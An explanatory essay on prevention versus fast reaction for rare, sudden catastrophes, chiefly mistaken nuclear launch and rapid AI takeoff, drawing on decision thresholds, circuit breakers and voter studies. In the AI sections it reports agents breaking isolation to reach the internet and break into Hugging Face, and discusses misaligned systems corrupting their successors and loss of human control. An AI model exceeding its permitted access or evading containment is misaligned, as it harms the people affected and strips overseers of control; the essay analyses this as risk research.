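# Prevention versus reaction in rare, sudden and very costly events: nuclear launch and rapid AI takeoff

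## What are prevention, contingency planning and reaction, and which events are in question?

Prevention, contingency planning and reaction are three ways of dealing with a possible disaster, and they differ mainly in when people act. *Prevention* is action taken in advance to make the event less likely. *Contingency planning* is deciding and rehearsing in advance who will do what, with which powers and tools, if the event begins. *Reaction* is action taken to stop or limit the event after it has begun or a warning has arrived. A related term, *resilience*, is the ability to survive and recover when prevention and reaction have both failed. The balance between these approaches shifts for a small class of disasters that are rare, unfold in minutes or weeks, and may be impossible to undo. The two main cases are a mistaken launch of nuclear missiles and a rapid rise in the capabilities of artificial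 intelligence.

A house fire shows the differences. Replacing old wiring is prevention. Agreeing with the family which window to climb out of, and checking that it opens, is contingency planning. Throwing a blanket over the burning pan is reaction, and so is everything the fire brigade does. Having insurance and a relative to stay with is resilience. Some measures fit two categories. Installing a sprinkler years ahead is contingency planning, because it does nothing until there is a fire, and its discharge is reaction.

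Disaster agencies use slightly different categories. *Key concepts*, a glossary from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), defines prevention much as above, as "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks". "Preparedness", in PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, is broader than contingency planning because it includes the capacity to anticipate and recover as well as to respond. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three defence layers (prevention, response and resilience) and counts some advance work as response because it helps only once the damage has started.

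*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also divides reaction into detection, verification, response and recovery, and divides response into containing a threat and neutralising it. Similarly, a fire crew that has knocked down the flames still has to check the roof for embers, because the fire can restart from them.

### What sets these events apart

Fire crews in a large city have seen hundreds of fires, and the local rules on wiring and exits are based on lessons from earlier ones, many of them fatal. There is no comparable experience with the events at issue here. No president has ever launched missiles on a warning of attack, and nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so people can rehearse only with invented scenarios.

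The events are also sudden. The *response window* is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the *point of no return*, after which no available action can stop the main harm. For a smouldering sofa, this may be long enough for even a slow, confused household to cope, but for a missile it is only minutes.

The scale of the harm makes rare, sudden events especially hard to handle. People usually overcome inexperience by doing something badly, surviving, and doing it better next time. They may not get another chance if the first failure kills millions of people or permanently removes human control over events.

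### Nuclear launch

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order (Congressional Research Service, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, 2024). An aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel that reportedly holds prepared war plans, a form of contingency planning. The president picks a plan and proves his identity with codes from a card, and officers carry the order out. They must obey if the order is legal, and doubts about its legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness", with no provision for debate.

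The haste comes from an option called *launch under attack*, which means firing land-based missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads land. If the warning is a *false alarm*, meaning that no attack is under way, using this option starts the war it was meant to respond to, so a country needs to be sure that an attack is real before it launches.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that nuclear missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled after launch. They also cannot be retargeted in flight, and they carry no self-destruct mechanism.

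The inability to stop a nuclear missile after launch is more a choice than a limit of engineering. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that safety officers could already blow up test missiles in flight, and calculated that a satellite transmitter of at most 12 watts could send a destruct code to a warhead in space. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy a weapon of its own launched by accident. Frankel found that the US government had deployed nothing that could do this, and he could not find even an official study of it. The obvious risk is that an enemy might steal or guess the code and disarm a launch the president had intended. Frankel thought that long random codes, a cap on the number of tries and split storage would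 make this risk very small, though he conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. A launch therefore remains irreversible, and anything that might stop a mistaken one has to happen beforehand.

### AI takeoff and loss of control

An *AI takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is *rapid* if it takes months or less. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Ord (2026) quotes at the start of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

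AI research at a present-day company consists of writing code, running experiments, preparing training data and deciding what to try next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that can do this work add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. The loop can run quickly when the improvement is in software, because a company can put the improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

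Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reports that AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which progress would feed on itself, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The speed of a takeoff is still disputed because several things slow progress. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more whether people or AI systems run it.

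The outcome that worries people most is *loss of control*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them enough access and permissions to do so. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

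A takeoff and a loss of control are different events. A takeoff under control might bring medical cures decades early, though it might also give one company or government overwhelming power, which is a separate danger. Control could also be lost gradually over many years without a takeoff, as institutions come to depend on systems that nobody oversees properly. But a rapid takeoff makes losing control more likely. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice faults, and that a *misaligned* system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, could corrupt the design of its successors. A slower pace would also let society learn from the harm done by moderately dangerous systems before it encountered very dangerous ones. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would remove that opportunity.

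### The condition a reaction has to meet

For any of these events, a reaction can work only if it fits inside the window:

*detection + verification + decision + action < response window*

The sum on the left is the *response lag*. One slow step can make it too long, even if the other three go well. Suppose a pan catches fire and nobody can save the kitchen after four minutes. The smoke alarm sounds after 30 seconds. The occupant takes a minute to confirm that the fire is real, half a minute to decide what to do, and 15 seconds to reach the fire blanket. The lag is two and a quarter minutes, so the kitchen survives. If there were no blanket and the nearest fire engine were eight minutes away, the first three steps would take just as long, but the lag would be ten minutes and the kitchen would be lost.

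Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the action also has to work. The steps also trade off against each other. The easiest way to save time is often to skimp on verification, but this raises the risk of acting on false alarms. Contingency planning shortens the lag because some of the decisions are made in advance, under less pressure. The calculation does not apply to prevention.

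In the nuclear case, the Congressional Research Service lists five steps: identifying, assessing, communicating, deciding and launching. All of them must fit within a missile flight of about half an hour, or half that from a submarine close to shore. Completing them in time gets American missiles away before an attack can destroy them or the means of commanding them, but it does not stop any incoming warheads. If the warning is false, the error must be caught before the American missiles launch.

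For an AI takeoff, both ends of the window are hard to date. A sign is detectable only if someone is in a position to see it, and companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so much of the automation of research could happen out of public view. A regulator might see the first sign months after the developer does. The window ends at the point of no return, which is the line between "extremely costly" and "impossible" on which Gruetzemacher bases a scheme for classifying incidents. Incidents short of that line call for a response plan, but beyond it no response would help, and only earlier investment in resilience could have. Nobody knows where the line lies, and Gruetzemacher adds that some kinds of incident could move too fast for human decision-making.

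### Bostrom's case against the reactive approach

The best-known argument that such dangers need a different kind of policy is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by trial and error, because these happened repeatedly and humanity as a whole survived each time. After an existential disaster, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable". He argues for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its moral drawbacks and economic costs.

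He adds that existing institutions and instincts are poor guides because they developed in response to other kinds of danger. He also says that everyone benefits from a reduction in existential risk, whether or not they paid for it, so markets will probably supply too little of it.

The core of Bostrom's argument seems right, but it only concerns a way of running policy over decades. It rules out learning by catastrophe, but it doesn't show that people couldn't halt a particular event partway through and survive to learn from it. People can also learn from *warning shots*, which are smaller incidents that reveal a danger while there is still time to prevent the larger one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. People learned that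 this could happen before any AI had taken control of the world.

The argument is also limited to the very worst outcomes. Bostrom excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which would be horrific but would not end humanity's prospects. A single missile fired by mistake would also fall outside the argument, because even if it destroyed the target city, the rest of the world would survive and learn from it.

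Foresight also has a weakness, as Bostrom's example of the first atomic bomb test shows. Some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know when they decide. A policy of prevention will therefore sometimes devote large resources to averting things that could never have happened, and it may be hard to tell those cases from the successes afterwards. Bostrom does not say how much prevention would be excessive.

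### Large, leverage and cascading risks

Whether a reaction can limit the harm depends on how that harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by how much damage occurs before anyone can respond and by the largest single jump in damage after that.

- A *large* risk is already enormous when it arrives. Their example is an asteroid strike; the fire equivalent is a wildfire front several miles wide when it reaches the village. Response has little to offer here, and effort goes better into deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards.
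- A *leverage* risk starts small and becomes a global catastrophe in very few steps, like a spark in a cellar full of gas. Such risks tend to sit in systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. There are few chances to intervene, although blocking even one step does a great deal of good.
- A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does, or an ordinary fire going from room to room. It usually offers more chances to respond, and early ones are worth much more than late ones.

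Their table of examples lists a nuclear war set off by a false alarm as a leverage risk. It is hard to disagree, since a handful of people in the chain of command can launch whole arsenals. The table gives the same label to an unforeseen burst of machine learning that produces an AI agent hostile to humans, but the label holds only if the trigger is a single algorithmic improvement. Otherwise, they write, the risk "could be rapidly cascading".

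The hedge on calling rapid AI takeoff a leverage risk has held up better than the classification itself. In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, someone decides at each generation of systems whether to train and deploy the next one. By the 2020 criteria, that looks more like a cascade, with many points at which people could intervene. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that an extremely fast cascade leaves little opportunity for any response. If the generations follow each other faster than a board or a government can meet, people can't use most of those points, and the takeoff behaves like a leverage risk.

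For cascades, they recommend detecting damage early, responding faster once it is detected, and making sure the cascade cannot disable the response. Their example is a power-cut plan stored only on a computer. An emergency plan for an AI incident has the same flaw if people can read it or carry it out only over the network on which the AI is running.

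## Why is fast response in such demand?

People ask for fast response because it works in most of the emergencies they know. Fires and epidemics start small and spread, so an early response faces a smaller problem. Politicians have an extra motive, because voters can see a rescue but rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented.

### What a delay costs

If the damage doubles every *d* days, a delay of *D* days multiplies it:

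*damage after the delay = damage now × 2^(D/d)*

Suppose a computer worm has infected 1,000 machines and the number doubles every three days. Technicians who stopped it today would have 1,000 machines to clean, but if they took nine days, the number would double three times, to 8,000. Of the 7,000 new infections, 4,000 would come in the last three days.

The damage a delay adds depends heavily on the doubling time. If damage doubles every 30 days, the same nine-day delay adds only 23%. If it doubles daily, the delay multiplies the damage by 512. For hourly doubling, the formula gives a 66-digit multiplier, which is impossible because the worm would run out of machines long before then. The formula holds only while there is plenty left to damage, and it assumes that the response stops the growth completely when it comes.

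The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the delay *D* to the doubling time *d*, so slowing the growth by some factor helps as much as speeding up the response by the same factor. In the example, halving the delay cuts the multiplier from 8 to about 2.8, and so does lengthening the doubling time from three days to six. Fire doors slow the spread of a fire even when nobody is awake to respond.

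### Losing the means to respond, and deterrence

Some events can destroy the means of responding to them. If a fire starts beside the only telephone in a house, the householder has to call for help before the telephone burns. The launch-under-attack option exists for the same reason. Missiles fired in retaliation would do much the same damage a day later, but by then they might have been destroyed. Better protection, such as a second telephone upstairs or missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find, makes a fast response less necessary.

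Deterrence adds to the demand for fast response. A threat to retaliate discourages an attack only if the adversary believes the other side could and would carry it out. If the adversary thinks it can destroy the missiles, or kill the people who give the orders, before anyone reacts, the threat is unlikely to deter it. Governments therefore have a reason to be ready to respond within minutes, and to let others know it, even if they hope never to act. But deterrence works only on somebody who is deciding whether to attack, so it cannot prevent a false alarm caused by a faulty sensor.

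### When events move faster than people

Computers keep getting faster, but human decisions do not. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) examines the consequences. A controller can hold a system steady if it keeps up with the system's changes, but if it falls behind, it can make things worse, like a helmsman who steers by where the boat was pointing a while ago and swings it further off course each time. Organisations have the same problem. An empire cannot hold a rebellious province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels need to dig in, and one remedy is to let local governors act on their own.

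Responding faster often brings most of its benefit when a system crosses a threshold, and a system that just misses the threshold may be almost useless. An airbag's control unit has to decide whether to inflate the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system could stop trains before the shaking reached them once detection, transmission and braking together took less time than the wave took to arrive.

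Sandberg applies this to AI takeoff, using Bostrom's division by speed. In a slow takeoff, society has time for considered decisions. In a fast one, events move too quickly for people to make decisions. At speeds in between, people have no time for deep thought but can still start actions they planned beforehand, which he calls "cached" actions. Contingency planning therefore matters most at these middle speeds, and a government that deliberates a little faster gains little at either extreme.

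He also points out that faster computing does not make evidence arrive sooner, so it does not remove the trade-off between speed and verification. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years before, and the price of oil jumped. Checking the message would have taken too long for traders competing on speed. Once the price was moving, they could no longer trade profitably on the truth alone.

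Some of the demand for speed comes from competition and has nothing to do with safety. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When the fastest competitor takes most of the winnings, everyone has a reason to go faster than would otherwise be sensible. He also cites a model of a race to build the first transformative AI in which the same pressure leads teams to neglect safety work, so earlier haste may cause an event that later requires a fast response.

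### Where fast reaction works

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear power reactor, or *scram*, is a fast response that works very well. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If the reactor's power climbs too high or the coolant pressure falls too low, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, the rods drop, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Losing electrical power also releases the rods. Several sensors measure each quantity, and the system typically acts when two out of four agree, which verifies the reading in a fraction of a second. Operators don't have to decide whether to shut down the reactor, because its designers chose the conditions for shutdown years earlier.

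Stock exchanges use a gentler form of fast response, pausing trading when prices fall sharply. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges adopted the first such rules after the crash of October 1987, and trading stopped four times under the current rules in March 2020. A halt gives investors time to read the news and decide what they think, though it doesn't fix whatever frightened them. It also slows a market in which machines trade within milliseconds to a speed people can follow.

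Both systems are *circuit breakers*, automatic stops that trip at a set threshold and that people can reset afterwards. They depend on four conditions and have failed when one was missing.

- **People know what the failure looks like.** Engineers can put a number on dangerous pressure. Sandberg says that a good trigger should be present whenever a stop is needed and absent whenever it is not. Otherwise the breaker misses real trouble or trips for nothing. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9% on the day, much of it lost within minutes, but the market-wide halt did not trip because its threshold was then 10%. Regulators later added limits for individual shares.
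- **There is a safe state to fall back to.** A closed market can stay closed overnight. A reactor is less obliging, because its fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. At Fukushima in 2011 the running reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck. Three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems.
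- **A false alarm is cheap.** An unnecessary scram costs the owner some electricity sales, and an unnecessary halt costs traders a quarter of an hour. Designers can therefore set the triggers cautiously. They can still overdo it. In January 2016 China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7%, and investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. On the fourth trading day the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule.
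- **People test the system often.** Operators test rods and sensors on a schedule, and occasional real trips give them more evidence. Tests under normal conditions can still miss a fault that matters only in abnormal ones. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button in 1986, the reactor was in an unusual state, and the graphite sections on the control rods briefly raised the power in part of the core instead of lowering it.

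A nuclear launch on warning fails at least two of these conditions, since a false alarm could start a war and nobody can recall the missiles. An AI takeoff fails the first, because nobody has seen one and there is no agreed indicator to monitor. It might pass the third, since an unnecessary pause in training a model costs money but is recoverable, so circuit breakers for AI are at least worth considering.

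### What voters have rewarded

The political demand for reaction is easiest to study in natural disasters, where governments spend money both before and after the event. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward spending on preparedness and spending on relief. Preparedness covers both prevention and contingency planning, including flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. Relief includes payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families. Some relief arrives long after the emergency, so the study compares spending before and after a disaster rather than fast and slow responses.

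They combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage over the three years before each vote. They then used a statistical model to test whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there was higher than usual, controlling for the county's usual loyalties, its previous vote and the national mood in each election year.

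Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects begun and finished within one presidential term, and large projects did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective help such as clearing debris. The money was not handed out at random, so other explanations remain possible, but the result held under many changes to the model.

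Federal spending followed voters' preferences, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the growing focus on relief came partly from criticism that focused on failures to help victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 offers weak evidence that voters care about the speed of relief as well as the amount. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that people remembered the botched response of the first days, which dominated the news, rather than the payments that followed. One case cannot prove this, and many other things could have affected those elections.

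### How much preparedness saves

The same study is the source of a much-quoted estimate that $1 of preparedness averts about $15 of damage. The calculation has three steps:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million. Dividing one by the other gives $7.37 saved per dollar within a single cycle.
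3. Flood defences last for more than one cycle. With an interest rate of 4% a year and wear of 6% a year, the savings over all future cycles come to about $15.

The standard error reported for the first step gives the figure a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, without counting uncertainty about the interest rate or the rate of wear. The figure is also an average over past projects. Governments probably build the most useful defences first, so the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

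The estimate also provides little support for contingency planning. When analysed separately, spending meant to improve the response, such as training for emergency crews, showed no significant effect on damage. The savings came from the rest of the spending, which was largely on physical protection. However, the estimate covered only damage to property and crops, so training that saved lives but no buildings would appear worthless.

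### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers asked people directly and mostly got a different answer.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent who was given no further information put 48% into preparedness, a far larger share than the government does. Other respondents first read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more on average, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings. How patient people were made a consistent difference to their choices, but whether they had lived through a disaster did not.

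Support for prevention was stronger in the surveys that Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, ran in 2021 and 2023. In the first, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at real ballots. Since 1990, voters had approved 82% of the disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them, against 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them. There were only 11 preparedness measures, and some were voted on soon after a disaster.

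*Prevention or relief?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants weighed relief against prevention for a fictional American community facing a flood. They did not support relief more than prevention, and they preferred prevention if the residents had been uncooperative with government policies.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, came closest to explaining the conflict. He showed 810 people in flood-prone southern Malawi pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament and asked which they would vote for. This was a *conjoint experiment*, which randomly varies several features of each option to measure how much each one matters. Respondents gave more credit for working on relief than for working on a preparedness plan. But they valued a plan that had limited the damage about as much as relief that had reached the village. They also seemed to give more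 credit for preparedness work after seeing several examples of it succeeding. Visiting the disaster site, which is easy to see but repairs nothing, helped a candidate more than any other feature.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured votes in elections where few people knew what their government had spent on flood defences, whereas the experimenters told people what the candidates had done. Most likely, voters approve of preparedness but seldom notice it, so officials get little credit for it. Officials may make matters worse by misjudging what voters want. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research on state legislators, reports that legislators typically assume voters care more about relief, when voters want more spending on both. One weakness of the experiments is that a survey can make prevention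 and relief equally visible, whereas the evening news does not.

### From floods to events that have never happened

The $15 estimate does not carry over to nuclear war or AI takeoff. Healy and Malhotra could calculate it only because natural disasters are common: 95% of their county records included at least one event that did $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. No such record exists for an event that has never happened. Each dollar spent on preventing one might be worth far more than $15, but a particular programme might achieve nothing, and nobody could tell from past results.

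The findings about voters apply partly to nuclear launch and AI takeoff. Voters can reward relief only if there are survivors, a working government and another election, all of which are likely after a small accident and doubtful after the worst ones. The finding that voters give little credit for prevention probably applies more fully. People can see a levee hold during a flood, but if 20 years pass without a disastrous AI takeoff, they will not know whether regulation prevented one or whether none was ever coming. Hartmann found that people valued preparedness when they learned that it had worked, which they cannot learn in this case. He also warns that his results may not apply where disasters are less frequent than in southern Malawi.

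A disaster elsewhere can create some public support for prevention. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, with strong support even in places that would gain little from it. Such support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, though the two polls asked slightly different questions. A warning shot from an AI system might likewise make prevention popular for a year or two.

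Defence spending is a more hopeful precedent because it shows that voters will pay to guard against something that has not happened. Gilens and colleagues note that Americans support it strongly, although it prepares for uncertain threats and brings most people no obvious benefit in peacetime. But much of the money buys ships, aircraft and missiles, which are visible means of response. A politician who wants credit for dealing with an unprecedented danger may still find it easier to announce a new response force than a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

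## Why does fast response achieve so little when an event is rare and sudden?

A faster response helps only if it arrives before the point of no return and does more good than harm. A sudden event leaves so little time that even a much faster response may be too late. When the event is also rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a response that is fast enough will usually be a response to a false alarm. Automation can make the response fast enough, but it often makes the problem of false alarms worse.

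### A faster response can still be too late

When an event has a sharp point of no return, a faster response helps only if it arrives before that point. Suppose that a response takes 60 minutes and the point of no return comes after 30. New sensors and better communications cut the response time to 40 minutes, which is a third faster but still too late to help. Cutting another 11 minutes would bring the response in just before the deadline, and any further cuts would only add a margin of safety. A fire brigade, by contrast, usually gains something from each minute it cuts from its response time.

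If nobody knows how long the window is, the value of a faster response is the chance that the window falls between the new lag and the old one:

*gain in the chance of being in time = P(new lag < window < old lag)*

If the window is equally likely to be any length from zero to two hours, cutting the lag from 60 minutes to 40 raises the chance of success from 50% to 67%. If the window is between 10 and 30 minutes, the same cut gains nothing, because 40 minutes is still too slow. People who disagree about whether to pay for faster response may therefore disagree about the length of the window, and for an event that has never happened, they have little evidence of how long it would be.

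Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that what counts as "fast" depends on the technology and institutions available to respond, so a window that is too short today may be long enough later. But the threats may also become faster.

### Most alarms are false

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It accounts for how likely the event was beforehand, which people often forget when an alarm sounds.

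Imagine a warning system for an attack that happens on average once in 10,000 years. The system detects 99% of real attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year. Over a million years there would be 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99, and a million false alarms:

*P(attack, given an alarm) = 99 / (99 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000*

So an alarm from a system that catches 99% of attacks is almost certainly false. There are so many false alarms that a second, independent check that passes 99% of real alarms and only 1% of false ones would still leave about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Further checks of the same quality would eventually establish whether an alarm was real.

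| Evidence so far | Real attacks (per million years) | False alarms (per million years) | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| One further check | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two further checks | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| Three further checks | 96 | 1 | 99% |

The table depends heavily on the checks being independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that also fools the second check, such as a fault in software that both checks use, the second check passes about 11% of false alarms instead of 1%. An alarm that passes it then has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being real.

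Attacks are more likely at some times than at others, so a sensible officer would take the news into account. If a political crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, an alarm that had passed one further check would have about an even chance of being real. But false alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, because more aircraft are in the air and more people are watching for threats.

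Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates how good a warning system must be to beat never acting. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents and the event happens on one day in 30, a warning must be at least 3.2 times as likely on a day with the event as on a day without it. By the same formula, an event that happens on one day in 10,000 requires a ratio of about 1,100. Stephenson adds that forecasts typically get worse at picking out events as the events become more extreme, which makes the higher ratio harder to reach.

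False alarms also make people slower to respond to real ones. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. The alarms worked, but the guards were used to false alarms and were slow to take these seriously. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled weather warnings that people obey less often after false alarms, and found that a forecaster can do better by requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

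### How sure should people be before they act?

The answer depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting carries an expected cost of *(1 − p)F*, because the action is a mistake only if the alarm is false. Waiting carries an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when

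*pM > (1 − p)F*, which rearranges to *p > F / (F + M)*

Doctors have used versions of this rule for decades. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But the doctor will want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting toxic chemotherapy.

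If an unnecessary shutdown of a power reactor costs $1 million in lost electricity sales and ignoring a real fault costs $100 billion, the threshold for shutting down is about 0.001%. If the reactor's alarms were as unreliable as those in the table, the first alarm would have a 0.01% chance of being real, which is ten times the threshold. The reactor should therefore shut down at once, and the engineers can look for the fault afterwards.

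For a nuclear launch on warning, *F* is the harm from a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. Since launching would not stop the attack, *M* includes only the missiles, and perhaps some of the ability to give orders, that the country would lose by not firing first. Even if *F* and *M* were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and an alarm that had passed two further checks would fall just short. If *F* were 99 times *M*, the president would need to be 99% sure the attack was real.

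Nobody can confidently estimate how bad these outcomes would be. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by working backwards from the probability, *p*. They calculate how many times greater the harm of wrongly failing to act must be than the harm of acting needlessly to justify acting, which is *(1 − p)/p*. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they judge that it would not be. At the 1% stage in the table, a launch would be justified only if waiting during a real attack would be about 100 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

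The threshold also depends on the response window, because *M* counts only the harm that acting would avert. If the response would come after the point of no return, *M* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no alarm justifies responding.

The rule minimises the average loss, so someone who could not survive the worst loss may reasonably act on weaker evidence than it requires. In Stephenson's example, based on freezing days, a false alarm rate of 8% was best for limiting the average loss, while 23% was best for limiting extreme losses. Accepting more false alarms makes sense when the precaution is cheap, as with gritting a road. With a launch on warning, acting on a false alarm is itself the extreme loss, so the same concern is a reason for more caution before launching.

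People who apply the rule by instinct may also start with the wrong probability. Nixon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the chance of disease in four clinical scenarios, both before and after a test. Someone who overestimates the probability will act too often, even with a sensible threshold.

### Haste makes mistakes more likely

In the table, skipping the second follow-up check would save five minutes but mean acting on a 1% chance instead of a 49% chance. Time pressure can also make people worse at interpreting the evidence they have, although experimental results are mixed.

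In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), ALQahtani and colleagues asked 42 senior internal medicine trainees to diagnose eight written cases. They repeatedly told some trainees that they were behind schedule and told the others that they had plenty of time. On average, the hurried trainees spent 96 seconds on each case and scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, while the others spent 152 seconds and scored 0.51.

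Norman and colleagues got a different result in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014). They gave 20 cases to about 200 doctors in training, asking some to work quickly and the rest to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45% right. The difference between the two experiments may be because Norman's fast group chose its own pace, whereas the doctors in the other experiment were repeatedly told they were falling behind. Mild haste may not make an experienced person less accurate when the case is a familiar type.

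A launch decision or an AI emergency also involves guessing what somebody else will do. Kocher and Sutter tested this kind of reasoning in *Time Is Money* (2006) with a game in which players choose numbers and do best by predicting the group's choices. Players with 15 seconds to decide earned less and learned the best strategy more slowly than players with two minutes. However, paying players more for quick answers sped up their decisions without making them worse.

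These studies used low-stakes tasks with a few dozen to a few hundred participants, and none of the tasks resembled a nuclear crisis. But they suggest that haste does more damage when the deadline is tight and the problem is unfamiliar, and both are true of a rare, sudden event.

### Nobody gets any practice

People are bad at spotting things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on luggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner, so the volunteers missed more tools even though the tools were no harder to see. A detection rate of 99% may therefore be optimistic for any system that relies on people to watch for something that almost never happens.

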